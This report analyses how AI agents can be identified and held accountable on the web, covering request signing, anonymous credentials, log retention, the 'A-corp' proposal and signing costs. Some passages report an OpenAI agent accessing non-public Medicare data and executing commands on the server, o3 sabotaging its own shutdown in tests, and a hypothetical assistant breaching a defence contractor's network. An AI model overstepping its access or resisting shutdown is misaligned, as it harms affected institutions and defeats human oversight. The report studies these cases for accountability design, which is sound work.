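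A challenge can ask for a signature, a login or proof that a person is present. Meunier and Major let a site refuse an unsigned request with a header that asks for a signature, and the agent then signs the request and tries again. This suits an operator that has a key but does not sign by default. An ordinary browser cannot respond, so a site that sent this challenge to everybody would lock out its human customers. A login identifies an account but not who is using it. A puzzle or a fingerprint check can show that a person was there at that moment, but the traveller can complete the check and hand the browser back to the agent.

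To refuse unsigned agents, a site has to guess which unsigned visitors are agents. Suppose the travel site's detector recognises 90% of unsigned agents and wrongly flags 1% of people. With 800 unsigned agents among the 9,800 visits, the site turns away 720 agents and 90 people, so one refusal in nine is a mistake. Once 900 agents sign, only 100 unsigned ones remain, and the same detector turns away 90 agents and 90 people, so half of the refusals are mistakes. A site should therefore relax its blocking of unsigned visitors as signing spreads, unless its detector improves or the remaining unsigned agents do unusual harm.

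These figures support letting unsigned visitors read public pages within a rate limit and challenging them only when they try to reserve, post or pay, since by then the site usually has more reason to ask and honest visitors are more willing to answer.

### Reasons to stay unnamed

Some visitors have legitimate reasons not to say who they are. *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping* (Brown, 2026) lists journalists who investigate a company through its website, researchers who study discrimination and pricing, security researchers, archives, and lawyers who collect evidence.

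Re:Create, an American copyright coalition whose analysis Brown cites, argues that mandatory identification would hamper reporting on dynamic pricing and algorithmic discrimination. For example, a researcher who suspects that a travel site charges more to people in some neighbourhoods might send the same hotel search from 50 locations and compare the prices. If each request carried the name of her university and the purpose of the study, the site could show the same low price for all 50, and she would find no discrimination.

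Private users may reasonably expect their agents to be able to check prices without identifying themselves, since a person can read the price lists in the windows of 30 hotels without giving a name.

Publishers reply that anonymous agents burden them. A news site may receive millions of automated requests and be unable to tell whether a search engine, an AI company, a data reseller or a researcher sent them, so it cannot manage the load sensibly or learn who is collecting its articles and why. Exempting researchers would not solve this by itself, because a site cannot verify that an anonymous visitor is a researcher, and resellers would claim the exemption too.

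The two sides' cases differ fairly clearly in volume. The pricing study needs 50 requests, or perhaps a few thousand, while the publishers complain of millions. A rule that required identification only above some number of requests per day would exempt most investigations and still cover bulk collection. The federal bill's first prohibition is close to such a rule because it requires a likely burden on the site. But it counts burdens on commercial operation, and a company caught overcharging a neighbourhood might call the lost customers such a burden. The second prohibition has no harm requirement, so a journalist whose AI agent poses as a shopper could break it with a single visit. A simple script that did the same without generative AI would not break it.

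An agent's operator can be anonymous to the site and still be identifiable to someone else. A university, for example, could keep a sealed record of which researcher ran which test, and open it if a court asks.

### What each level reveals about the user

How much privacy the traveller gives up depends on which records a site can link, and which records several sites could link if they pooled them.

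| Level | What one site can link | What several sites can link together |
|---|---|---|
| Account | All visits and bookings under the account | All of them, if the agent carries one portable identity |
| Session token | The requests of one visit, and later visits if the token names the same user | Nothing, if each site gets a different pseudonym |
| Signed request | Requests from the same operator, with its customers mixed together | The operator's presence everywhere, but not the customer's |
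| Transaction | Payer, goods and price | Little by themselves, but the bank or wallet sees payments at all of them |

Request signing preserves some anonymity when many people use the same company's agent, because the signature identifies only the company. If the booking company has 200,000 customers who all appear as `booking-agent.example`, a signature narrows the visitor down to one of 200,000. If a developer runs an agent only for himself, the signature identifies him. Meunier and Major accept that their protocol reduces anonymity and say that agents meant to stay unidentified should not use it. They advise operators to avoid long-lived, globally unique key identifiers and not to sign information that would let sites match activity across contexts.

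Visits can also be linked without an identifier. Two searches for a room in Lyon on 11 December with a cot and a ground-floor bathroom probably come from the same family, even if they are made under different names. An agent that uses a separate pseudonym at each of 30 hotels can still be linked across them if it sends every hotel the same detailed request.

### Proving a property without giving a name

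Site operators often ask for a visitor's name when they only need to know something else, such as whether the visitor is one of 10,000 identical bots. Anonymous credentials can assure them that it is not, without identifying the visitor.

#### Privacy Pass

In Privacy Pass, which the IETF standardised in June 2024, an attester checks something about the visitor, such as whether it uses a genuine device or has an account in good standing. An issuer then signs a token, which the site accepts as proof of the check. Apple's devices have used Privacy Pass since 2022 so that people can skip CAPTCHAs.

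The issuer must not be able to recognise the token later, so it signs the token without seeing it. One version of the standard does this with blind RSA signatures. In a toy example, the issuer publishes 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. All results below are remainders after division by 33.

1. The agent's software picks a random token, 5, and a random blinding number, 2. It computes 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7, and sends 7 to the issuer.
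2. The issuer signs by raising what it received to its secret power. 7⁷ leaves 28, which it sends back.
3. The software divides out the blinding number: 28 ÷ 2 = 14. This is the signature on 5.
4. The software gives the travel site the pair 5 and 14. The site computes 14³ = 2,744, which leaves 5, so the signature is valid.

The third step works because the issuer's secret power undoes the cubing, which leaves the blinding number as a plain factor. The issuer has seen 7 and 28, and the site has seen 5 and 14. For any other usable token, some blinding number would also have produced 7, so the issuer and the site cannot match their records even if they cooperate. Real systems use numbers of more than 600 digits and sign a hash of the token.

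The site keeps a list of spent tokens, so nobody can use one twice. If the attester approves only 20 tokens per customer per day, a site can limit traffic without knowing who the customers are.

Because a token reveals nothing about its holder, an approved customer can pass theirs to someone else, and a buyer can collect tokens from many customers. If a visitor with a valid token makes a fraudulent booking, neither the site nor the issuer can find out who it was. Tokens also keep visitors anonymous only if the issuer has many customers. An issuer that serves only three agent companies narrows each visitor down to one of three. Tokens therefore suit page views, the kind of traffic that Rescorla and Barnes's proposal for anonymous bot authentication also targets, but a hotel that holds a room needs to know more about the visitor.

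#### Personhood credentials

A token of this kind also doesn't let a site recognise a visitor it has banned. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes a credential that would make this possible. An issuer, such as a government office, gives each person at most one. The holder can prove to a site that they have a valid credential without revealing which one. The site receives a pseudonym that is always the same for that person at that site and different at every other site.

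The travel site could therefore ban a fraudster, who could not then return under a new pseudonym. If 30 hotels pooled their records, a guest of all 30 would appear under 30 unrelated pseudonyms. Anyone who wanted 10,000 accounts would need the credentials of 10,000 people.

The credential proves that its holder is a person, but the holder can give it to an agent. Adler and colleagues treat this partly as a benefit, since an agent could show that a real person stands behind it without naming them. A hundred copies of the traveller's agent would all appear under one pseudonym, so the site could limit them together. But a dating site or forum could not use the credential to check whether a human is writing.

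The paper also describes risks that cryptography does not remove. People without the documents an issuer requires would lose access, some people would want to steal or buy others' credentials, and issuers would gain power over who can take part online. Having several issuers reduces that power, but a person could then get one credential from each issuer instead of one in total.

### Who decides which agents get in

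Request signing raises a similar worry about power. A site can check any operator's signature itself, but many sites leave this to the company that protects them from attacks, and only a few such companies are large. Cloudflare, for instance, recognises signed agents only from operators it has verified. In *The Web Does Not Need Gatekeepers* (2025), the blogger positiveblue criticises this arrangement and argues for open protocols in place of one vendor's approval.

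The *DRAFT Charter* for the IETF working group asked for particular attention to barriers facing new bots and new sites, and said that the architecture should not introduce new "choke points" around the identity of bots. It also included plans for guidance for operators that would cover the effects on the openness of the web.

The protocol itself largely meets that aim. An operator needs only a web address and a key, and no central body hands out names. Meunier and Major let each site decide for itself whom to admit. Defenders can also argue that newcomers were worse off when recognition depended on owning IP addresses. A small site cannot assess thousands of operators, so it may have no realistic alternative to a protection company.

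Closed lists of approved agents can still form on top of an open protocol. The working group leaves bots' reputations out of its work, which avoids a single official blacklist but also means that each protection company builds its own list by its own rules. A new booking company that satisfies one protection company may have to start again with the next. The default setting matters most, because few site owners will change it. If the default blocks every signed agent that the protection company has not approved, that company has in effect decided for all its customers.

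Conflicts of interest make the problem worse. Google runs agents, and one of its employees co-wrote the signature draft. Amazon sells agents and excludes other companies' agents. These facts don't show that either company has abused its position, but they are a reason to want admission rules that outsiders can inspect.

Protection companies could reduce the concern without any new standard. They could verify every signature, whether or not they have approved the operator, and pass the result to the site. They could publish their criteria, give reasons for a rejection and offer an appeal. An unknown operator with a valid signature could start with a low rate limit and earn a higher one, as a new account does on a travel site. Lawmakers who make signing compulsory should ask for at least these measures, because a small operator would otherwise have to sign by law with no assurance that anyone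 would recognise the signature.

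## Tracing an action to a responsible person

When something goes wrong, somebody has to find out who is responsible. Suppose the traveller wants a room in Lyon on Friday night, but the reservation is for Saturday. The traveller arrives on Friday to a full hotel, and the hotel keeps a room free on Saturday for a guest who has gone home. The traveller may have typed the wrong day, the agent may have misread the right one, the travel site may have recorded the wrong date, or a thief may have made the booking with a copied credential. A different party should bear the cost in each case, but the reservation looks the same in all four.

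### From the reservation back to the instruction

An investigator can work backwards in five steps:

1. The travel site finds the request that created the reservation, here the `POST` request of 14:11 for booking 7731. It sets aside a copy, with the credential, signature and body, before routine deletion removes it.
2. The site identifies the agent operator from the address in the signature, the client named in the token or the label on the account.
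3. The operator, here the booking company, finds the session or running copy that sent the request.
4. The operator looks up the principal behind that session, unless the account or token has already identified the traveller to the site.
5. The operator compares what the traveller typed, what the model produced and what the software sent.

The fifth step distinguishes between the four explanations. If the traveller typed "Friday" and the software sent Saturday's date, the company's agent made the mistake. If the software sent Friday's date, the site is at fault. If the traveller typed "Saturday", the traveller has to pay. If the company has no matching session, a thief may have made the booking, or the company may have deleted the record.

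Between the second and third steps, the trace passes from the site's records to the company's, so both need to contain a shared value, such as the reservation number for a booking. The site should also store the public key it used to check the signature, because operators replace their keys, and nobody can check a December signature in March against a directory that lists only the March key.

### Where the trail stops at each level

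| What the site logged | Whom it identifies directly | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller's own account | Traveller | Whether the traveller or an agent acted, and whose agent |
| Agent's own account, linked to the traveller | Agent and traveller | Which copy of the agent acted |
| Session token with an actor claim | Traveller and booking company | What the traveller asked for |
| Signed request | Booking company | Which of its customers was behind the request |
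| Signed approval of the final basket | Traveller, with the room and price | Why the traveller approved that basket |
| None of these | Owner of the network address | Everything else |

If the hotel can identify only the traveller's account, it will treat the mistake as the traveller's, and the traveller will then have to prove that an agent acted and find its operator. A session token spares the traveller that work and narrows the search to one 15-minute period.

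A signed request lets the hotel reliably trace a reservation to the booking company, but the hotel needs the company's help to trace it any further. If the signature covers only the host name, the company could also deny having made the reservation.

The signed approval is the hotel's best evidence. If the basket listed "Saturday 12 December" and the traveller approved it, the hotel has a strong claim to payment, even if the original instruction was for Friday. Limits approved in advance are weaker evidence, because if they don't specify a date, a booking for either night would fall within them.

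Identifying the agent by account, session or action does not show what the traveller told it to do. The traveller may remember, but the booking company holds the detailed record and has an interest in the outcome.

### Identifiers for single instances

Chan's proposal to give each running instance its own identifier would make the third step easier. Aircraft identifiers work similarly, picking out one particular Boeing 747 and also leading to information about others of the same type. An instance identifier on booking 7731 would lead to the session that made the booking. It could also show whether other instances of the same agent had been booking the wrong nights, which would point to a fault in the software.

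Instance identifiers help most with actions that leave no receipt. A booking has a number, but a price search or a message to the clerk does not. If 40 of the company's agents are searching the travel site in the same second, the company can match a search to a customer only by comparing times and search terms. If the site logged an instance identifier with each search, the company could look up the session directly.

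The operator issues these identifiers, however, so a dishonest operator can reuse them or attach them to the wrong customer. Operators would also have to agree on what counts as one instance. If the clerk replies six hours later and the software restarts the agent with the saved conversation, the agent could keep its old identifier or get a new one. For tracing, the new run should have its own identifier and a reference to the old one, because a different model version may have written the agent's second message.

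Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) discuss instance identifiers, verifiable identities for agents and permission systems with auditable logs in the *International AI Safety Report*'s November 2025 update on technical safeguards. They judged it too early to tell whether such schemes would be effective or practical at scale, and named cost, integration with existing systems and tampering as the open problems. It is still too early to tell for instance identifiers. Web Bot Auth and MCP, the standards that have advanced furthest since then, identify the operator or the user and do not require an identifier for the instance.

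### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was researching medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, it retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal.

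Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, found from archived copies of the portal's code that it signed in every visitor automatically as a guest, so there was no account to trace. For that reason, some security researchers doubted that the agent had hacked anything. In an email to the government that later became public, OpenAI described the model making the server carry out instructions and creating a small test file on it, which goes beyond reading an open page. The agent's activity logs could settle the remaining dispute, but Martin reported on 25 September that neither side had released them, so outsiders could not tell whether the agent's requests carried anything that identified OpenAI.

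The attribution came from the operator's records. By 12 August OpenAI's security team had documented the incident in a review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that the company was reviewing this activity because of the Hugging Face intrusion in July. The trace therefore ran from the agent's session to the site, the reverse of the five steps. It ended quickly because OpenAI was the developer, operator and principal.

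#### Why the government learned of it in September

The incident went unnoticed for 54 days, and OpenAI then knew of it for at least 29 more before telling anyone in the Australian government. According to Bot Mutiny, the company said it had wanted to complete its investigation and then give the agencies a detailed account. It conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for both the unauthorised access and the company's response.

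On 10 September, OpenAI emailed the notice to an address where the public reports security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, checked that inbox once a day and found the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

A signature on each request could have shortened the first delay. OpenAI's network equipment would have had to add it, because nobody can rely on an agent without safeguards to sign its own requests. The portal's log would then have contained the company's address on 19 June. Someone at the agency would still have had to notice the unusual requests, but they could have contacted OpenAI the same day.

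Outsiders can sometimes trace agents' activity to a company without any identifier. Martin describes how Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, used the public records of urlquery.net, a service that scans web addresses, to study attacks on three other sites in May and June. Transluce linked the attacks to groups of agents that earlier reports had attributed to OpenAI. OpenAI replied that much of this activity overlapped with cases it was already reviewing. Such evidence is unlikely to show which session acted or on what instruction.

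### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

The dates in the Medicare case give a rough idea of how long a site needs to keep its logs. If the agency had deleted its server logs after 90 days, the records of 19 June would have been gone on 17 September. According to Bot Mutiny, the agency first asked OpenAI for details five days later, on 22 September. Logs kept for 30 days would have been gone before OpenAI discovered the incident.

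The EU AI Act sets a longer minimum for high-risk AI systems. Their providers and deployers must keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, but not ordinary hotel bookings. The booking company may therefore decide how long to keep its agent's logs, as long as it follows data protection law, which forbids keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires.

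Six months would be a sensible period for agents' consequential actions too:

| Who | What to keep | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Requests that reserve, post, pay or delete, with the credential, signature and public key | Six months after the action, or after the stay for a booking |
| Site | Other requests | 30 days, or six months if the site holds non-public data |
| Agent operator | Which customer was behind each session, the instruction, the model's output and the requests sent | As long as the site keeps its record of the same action |
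| Principal | The approval and the confirmation | Until the stay and any dispute are over |

The operator's record is the most revealing because it includes whatever the traveller typed, but it is also the easiest to alter after a complaint. The operator could make changes detectable by sending the site a hash of the session's log and a random number along with the reservation. The hash would not reveal the traveller's words, but the site could use it to check whether a log produced later had been changed.

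The right to obtain these records depends on who is asking. Under the EU's data protection regulation, the traveller can ask the booking company and the travel site for a copy of their own personal data. National authorities can require the provider of a high-risk system to hand over its logs. The hotel has no comparable right, but it can rely on the travel site's terms if they oblige operators to answer complaints, or it can go to court. In the United States, a plaintiff can often sue an unknown defendant as "John Doe" and then ask the court for a subpoena to whoever has the defendant's name.

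None of these rules would have made OpenAI tell Services Australia sooner. Breach-notification laws generally require the organisation that held the data to give notice. A lawmaker who wants operators to report what their agents do to others would have to create a separate duty with its own deadline. The deadline should run from the discovery of the incident, because one that starts only when the investigation is complete would permit the same delay.

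### Thin and thick identity

The Medicare trace ended at a company whose instruction to its agent was harmless. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that such cases will be common and that finding the responsible human will often not be enough. They distinguish "thin" identity, which ties every AI action to a human principal, from "thick" identity, which separates one AI actor from another. Thick identity sorts AI systems into lasting units with stable, coherent goals, so that the law can penalize the actor itself.

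In one example, a person in 2030 lets an assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends out cheap open-source agents to survey nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. By then the open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the connection. Thin identity would link that agent to the person or company that sent it. Thick identity would establish whether the 17 copies are one actor or 17, which is harder to determine.

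Thin identity is arguably insufficient because human principals may be abroad, dead or unable to pay, and even a solvent principal often could not have prevented the harm. Supervising every decision of an AI agent would cost more than the agent is worth. Similarly, if the law could punish only the employer when a shop employee commits murder, the employee, who is best placed to prevent the crime, would have no reason to refrain.

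Second, agents pursue goals and adapt to obstacles and negative consequences, so penalties should change their behaviour whether or not they feel anything. Third, a penalty works only if it reaches the actor that caused the harm. The paper illustrates this with twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame and Betty doesn't care about her, punishment never deters Betty. If each twin only wants one of them to succeed, no matter which, they will arrange for one to take the punishment while the other carries on.

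### The A-corp

The proposed remedy is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company owned by people and run by AI systems. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its founders would have to disclose who owns it. An AI manager would hold the company's private key and issue limited tokens to other agents. One token might let an agent view network settings but not change them, and another might let an agent spend up to 100 dollars.

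Every action the law attributes to the A-corp would carry a digital certificate, which the other party would check against a public registry. The registry could also list limits, so a purchase above the limit would fail the check. An A-corp could not excuse itself by saying that one of its agents had exceeded instructions, because the law would not treat the agent as separate from the A-corp.

In the booking, the travel site would log the certificate with the reservation. The hotel could trace the certificate to a token, the token to the A-corp, and the A-corp to its owner. This combines an account-like registry entry with identification of each transaction. The scheme would not show whether the traveller said Friday or Saturday, so the hotel would still need the operator's log.

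An action traced through an A-corp leads to whoever owns it, which is the traveller if each traveller has one, or the booking company's owners if the company runs one for all its customers. Arbel and colleagues would limit the owners' liability to their stake, as in an ordinary company, though a court could hold them liable for more if they had put in too little money or used the company to hide fraud. On privacy, they compare A-corps to payment cards, where the merchant doesn't learn the cardholder's identity without legal process, but their plan also requires public ownership records. Unless access to those records is restricted, 30 hotels could look up the traveller behind an A-corp.

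#### How thick identity would emerge

With A-corps, nobody would have to decide whether 17 copies of an AI are one agent. AI agents need money and computing power to reach any goal, and an A-corp's manager would lose both if it gave broad powers to an agent with different aims, so it would share control only with agents whose goals match its own. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money and disappear. Each surviving A-corp would behave like a single actor that fines and damages could deter.

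According to the paper, voluntary adoption would not be enough because a pedestrian cannot choose which AI-driven car hits them, some agents will lie, and some businesses prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. Agents that take economically significant actions would eventually have to register, and businesses would have to check their credentials or risk sharing the liability.

#### Objections that the proposal anticipates

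Here, "want" describes only behaviour. The scheme requires agents to act to bring about particular results, but it does not require them to have desires or fears.

Another objection is that an AI might behave well until its A-corp has made it powerful, and then turn on people. Arbel and colleagues answer that a misaligned AI would seek resources anyway, and that an A-corp's assets are easier to monitor and confiscate legally than hidden ones. An AI that prospers under the law also has more to lose by breaking it, and other A-corps would have reason to help stop an AI that turned on people.

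Finally, A-corps could concentrate wealth in AI-run companies and gradually take control of the economy from people. Even without A-corps, though, the gains from automation might go to a few AI developers. Governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, and voters could exclude them from critical sectors.

### Testing the premises

The argument depends on agents having goals stable enough for a fine to influence, and the evidence for that is mixed. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. The model resisted less when the researchers told it to allow "the machine" to be shut down instead of "yourself". If a few words can change the behaviour that much, it may not reflect a lasting goal. The paper also links to a simulation in which language models respond to changing legal penalties, but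 it gives no figures from it.

The booking agent exists for 12 minutes, but a court might fine its A-corp two years later. The fine can influence only an agent that lasts, such as the manager, or a developer who trains later models to avoid fines. Selection is also slow, and it removes companies that lose money, whatever the reason. A profitable A-corp would survive if its victims could not trace it, so thick identity needs reliable thin identity first.

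Certificates also have a gap, as the Medicare case shows. An agent needs one to sign a contract or move money, because the other party will insist on it, but not to send requests to a portal that admits every visitor as a guest. The proposed duty to present credentials applies when agents transact, so it might not cover such requests. A site that wants credentials in its logs would still need request signing.

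Other legal scholars had already criticised the general idea. Arbel and colleagues cite Lynn LoPucki, who wanted to ban algorithms from running businesses because he expected such entities to be useful mainly for crime and to move to the least regulated jurisdictions. They reply that governments can control access to large markets and computing power. Maarten Herbosch thought that agents' constant need for human guidance weakened the case for legal personhood. That objection is weaker now that agents take on longer tasks.

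Deven Desai and Mark Riedl argue that existing technical and commercial systems already restrain agents considerably, and that people and the firms deploying agents should remain responsible. A travel booking supports their argument. If the traveller sets a limit of 200 euros, the wallet can refuse a 240-euro payment without anyone having to decide what the agent is or make it a company. Lawmakers could adopt the public registry and the limited tokens first, with a named person or firm responsible for each entry, and leave AI-run companies for later.

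## Measuring what each level costs

Every identifier described so far uses some bandwidth, computing time, storage or human attention. For the booking, the first three are small even when the operator signs all 180 requests. The traveller's attention is much scarcer, and people who have to approve too many actions stop reading what they approve.

### Bytes

The test vectors in the Web Bot Auth draft contain complete signature headers, so anyone can measure their length. The table gives their length in bytes, excluding line endings, for the draft's two algorithms.

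| Header | Ed25519 | RSA |
|---|---|---|
| `Signature-Agent` | 54 | 54 |
| `Signature-Input` | 287 | 294 |
| `Signature` | 106 | 362 |
| One request | 447 | 710 |
| 180 requests | 80,460 | 127,800 |

An Ed25519 signature is 64 bytes, but it takes up 88 characters in a header because it has to be encoded as text. The nonce takes up 97 of the 287 bytes in `Signature-Input`. The nonce and the algorithm's name are optional, and an operator that leaves out both sends 336 bytes per request.

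Signing the whole booking with Ed25519 therefore adds about 80 KB, roughly the size of a small photograph on a hotel page. A site that takes 1,000 signed requests a second receives 447 KB of signature headers a second, or 3.6 megabits.

The session token with an actor claim, shown earlier, is about 358 bytes if the authorisation server signs it with Ed25519 and the agent sends it in the usual header. Over 180 requests, that adds up to 64 KB, which is close to the overhead of signing.

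#### Why compression favours the reused signature

HTTP/2 compresses headers with a method called HPACK, and HTTP/3 uses one called QPACK. Both ends of a connection keep a table of header lines they have already exchanged. When a line repeats exactly, the sender sends a reference to the table, typically one byte, instead of the line.

A session token stays the same throughout the visit, so it adds 358 bytes to the first request and one byte to each of the other 179, for a total of 537 bytes. A signature that the operator computes once and attaches to every request adds nearly as little. Its three headers add 447 bytes to the first request and three bytes to each later one, for a total of 984 bytes over the booking.

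A fresh signature for each request has a new time, nonce and value, so only the `Signature-Agent` line and the names of the other two headers repeat. The remaining 365 bytes must be sent each time, so the booking still needs about 66 KB. HPACK can reduce this somewhat by encoding common characters more briefly. The signed statements that bind a session token to a key (DPoP) also compress badly because they change with every request.

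Meunier and Major warn operators not to reuse signatures to improve compression, because a thief can replay a reused signature. They add that software may leave signatures out of the compression table. Few operators should be tempted to reuse them, since doing so saves only 65 KB over 12 minutes.

#### Post-quantum signatures

A large enough quantum computer could work out an Ed25519 or RSA private key from the public key. NIST has standardised replacements that should resist this, and ML-DSA-44 is the most likely choice for web traffic. Its signatures are 2,420 bytes long, or 3,228 characters in a header. With the other two headers unchanged, each request would carry 3,587 bytes of signature data and the whole booking would carry 646 KB, eight times as much as with Ed25519. Compression would not help, because each signature is new.

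Falcon-512, which NIST is still standardising, has signatures of about 656 bytes. It would bring the booking down to 222 KB.

An operator has little reason to switch early to post-quantum signatures. An attacker needs a working quantum computer at the moment of forging, and a signature that expires after a minute is useless years later. *Post-Quantum Authentication of IoT Data on Ethereum* (Sie, 2026) deals with sensors in the field, whose keys are hard to replace. A booking company can publish a new key in an afternoon, but the companies that check its signatures would also have to support the new algorithm. Cloudflare's set-up instructions provide for Ed25519 keys.

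The same study found that signing every sensor record with ML-DSA cost 8.7 times as much as using today's usual method, mainly because the blockchain charges for data. Signing a batch of 100 records once was far cheaper. A booking agent can't batch its requests because each depends on the reply to the one before, but it could sign a single fingerprint of all 180 at the end. That signature would give an investigator good evidence, but it would come too late to help the site decide whom to admit, and an agent that crashed or misbehaved would never send it.

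### Processing and delay

Published timings differ by a factor of two or three, depending on the processor and the code. Sie found that ML-DSA-44 takes 61 microseconds (millionths of a second) to sign and 18 to verify on one core of a server processor. *Evaluating Post-Quantum and Hybrid Signatures for Blockchains* (2026) gives 185 and 46.

According to a Cloudflare comparison, signing with Ed25519 takes 0.15 times the work of signing with ML-DSA-44, and verifying takes 1.3 times the work. Multiplying the two sets of timings by those ratios gives 9 to 28 microseconds for signing and 23 to 60 for verifying. *Verify/Ed25519 (History)*, an older benchmark page from the blockchain company Mysten Labs, lists a direct measurement of 56 microseconds for one verification, which is within that range.

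At 56 microseconds per signature, the travel site spends 10 milliseconds checking all 180 signatures, spread over 12 minutes. The booking company spends at most 5 milliseconds making them. These benchmarks leave out reading the headers and rebuilding the signed text, which add a little more time. A site that receives 1,000 signed requests a second would use about 5.6% of one processor core to check the signatures.

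The signature algorithm determines how the computing is split between the operator, which signs, and the site, which checks. By Cloudflare's ratios, signing with RSA-2048 takes more than 500 times as much computing as signing with Ed25519, while checking takes less than a third as much. ML-DSA-44 also shifts work to the operator, but much less. The booking company would need 11 to 33 milliseconds to sign the booking, and the site would need 3 to 8 milliseconds to check it.

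#### Fetching the key

The first request from an unfamiliar operator takes far longer because the site has to fetch the operator's key directory. It opens a connection, sets up encryption and requests the file, which takes about three round trips. If a round trip between the two servers takes 50 milliseconds, the fetch takes 150 milliseconds, as long as checking nearly 2,700 signatures. The processor can do other work during the fetch, but the agent has to wait for it to finish.

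A site that keeps each operator's directory for 24 hours fetches it once a day. The five-minute limit suggested earlier as a defence against stolen keys would raise that to 288 fetches a day per operator, which is still fewer than two a second for 500 operators. The site can refresh the file in the background before it expires, so no visitor waits. Meunier and Major also advise sites to combine simultaneous fetches of the same directory and to remember a failed fetch for no more than five minutes.

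Session tokens can cause a longer delay. If the site checks the token with the authorisation server at every request to detect withdrawn consent immediately, and each check takes 50 milliseconds, the booking takes nine seconds longer. Checking once a minute would add 0.6 seconds in total, but a withdrawn token could keep working for up to a minute.

#### Verifying once

Exchanging a signature for a session credential spreads the work of checking the signature over all the actions in the session. The table is based on the assumption that the credential expires at the same time as the signature.

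| Signatures during the visit | Site's checking time | Signature headers sent | Time a stolen session credential works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180, one per request | 10 ms | 80 KB | No such credential exists |
| 12, one per minute | 0.7 ms | 5.4 KB | Up to 1 minute |
| 1, for the whole visit | 0.06 ms | 0.4 KB | Up to 12 minutes |

The site also gives up evidence. With one signature for the visit, the other 179 requests, including the reservation, arrive unsigned.

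Saving ten milliseconds does not justify the exchange for a travel site. The exchange makes more sense for a site that receives many thousands of requests a second for public pages, or once signatures are as large as ML-DSA's.

### Storage

To catch a replayed signature, the site has to remember each nonce until the signature expires. At 1,000 signed requests a second and 64 bytes per nonce, the sums are:

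- for one-minute signatures, 1,000 × 60 × 64 bytes = 3.84 MB
- for 24-hour signatures, 1,000 × 86,400 × 64 bytes = 5.5 GB

A real database needs several times as much, because it also stores an index and expiry times. Only the first amount would still fit easily in a cheap server's memory. The nonces for the booking alone take 11.5 KB.

Sharing the list among several servers is harder than storing it, because the site has to look up and record each nonce in a single step. Otherwise, two copies of a request that arrive together could both pass. If that step takes a millisecond over the site's internal network, it takes about 18 times as long as checking the signature. Meunier and Major also advise sites to limit what they store. Recording a nonce only after verifying the signature prevents strangers from filling the list with junk.

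Logs take much more space because the site keeps them longer. At 1,000 requests a second, the Ed25519 headers alone add 39 GB a day, or 1.2 TB over the 30 days suggested earlier for ordinary requests. Signatures look random, so compressing the logs saves little space. With ML-DSA-44, the headers would take 9.3 TB over the same period.

In the booking, at most eight of the 180 requests are worth keeping for six months: the reservation, the two messages and up to five payment requests. If all the site's traffic looked like this, the headers of those requests would fill about 0.3 TB in six months. A site short of space can keep the full signature for these requests and only the operator's address for the rest.

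### Setting up and maintaining keys

For a small company, setting up and maintaining an identification scheme usually costs more than running it, and the level determines who does that work.

Identifying agents by account puts most of the work on the agent's side. An agent that books at 30 hotels' own websites needs 30 accounts, each linked to the traveller. Session tokens put most of the work on the site, which has to build or rent an authorisation server, though the traveller still has to approve the agent at each of the 30 sites.

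Request signing requires nothing from the traveller and, in principle, no separate setup for each site. The operator sets up signing once, and software can then replace the keys on a schedule. The operator also has to apply to Cloudflare for recognition, and other protection companies may have their own procedures. This is little work for a large agent company, but a developer with one agent may spend more time on the applications than on the technical setup.

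Small sites can check signatures on their own servers. The web server add-on described in ModPageSpeed's *Verify AI crawlers with Web Bot Auth* does this and labels each request with the bot's name. It is off by default and only reports what it finds. The site owner has to keep a list that matches key identifiers to bots' names, and a key identifier changes whenever the operator replaces its key. An owner who recognised 20 operators that changed keys monthly would have to make 240 edits a year unless software made them.

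Sites behind a content delivery network can let the network check signatures, as Akamai does at its own servers. One stored copy of a key directory then serves many sites, so the slow first fetch happens less often. For a small site, this option takes the fewest resources.

### Asking a person

The delays described so far are in milliseconds, but human approval takes seconds. The best available measure of approval time comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent through a day of emails, an airport trip and small purchases. The group that had to approve all 18 actions one by one spent 142 seconds on them, or 7.9 seconds per action.

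At that speed, approving all 180 of the booking's requests would take 24 minutes, twice as long as the visit. Approving only the payment takes about eight seconds. A purchase that the traveller approves under Google's payment protocol needs five signatures. Sie timed P-256, a common algorithm, at 22 microseconds to sign and 70 to verify, so making and checking all five takes about 0.46 milliseconds, roughly 1/17,000 of the time the traveller takes to approve the payment.

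#### Whether people read the prompts

Seven of Yan's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. People asked to approve each action separately still allowed 40% of these. Excluding a harmless phone call to the airport, which 30 of 34 people allowed, the share falls to 32%. No real money was at stake, and 18 prompts are too few to show the effect of months of use.

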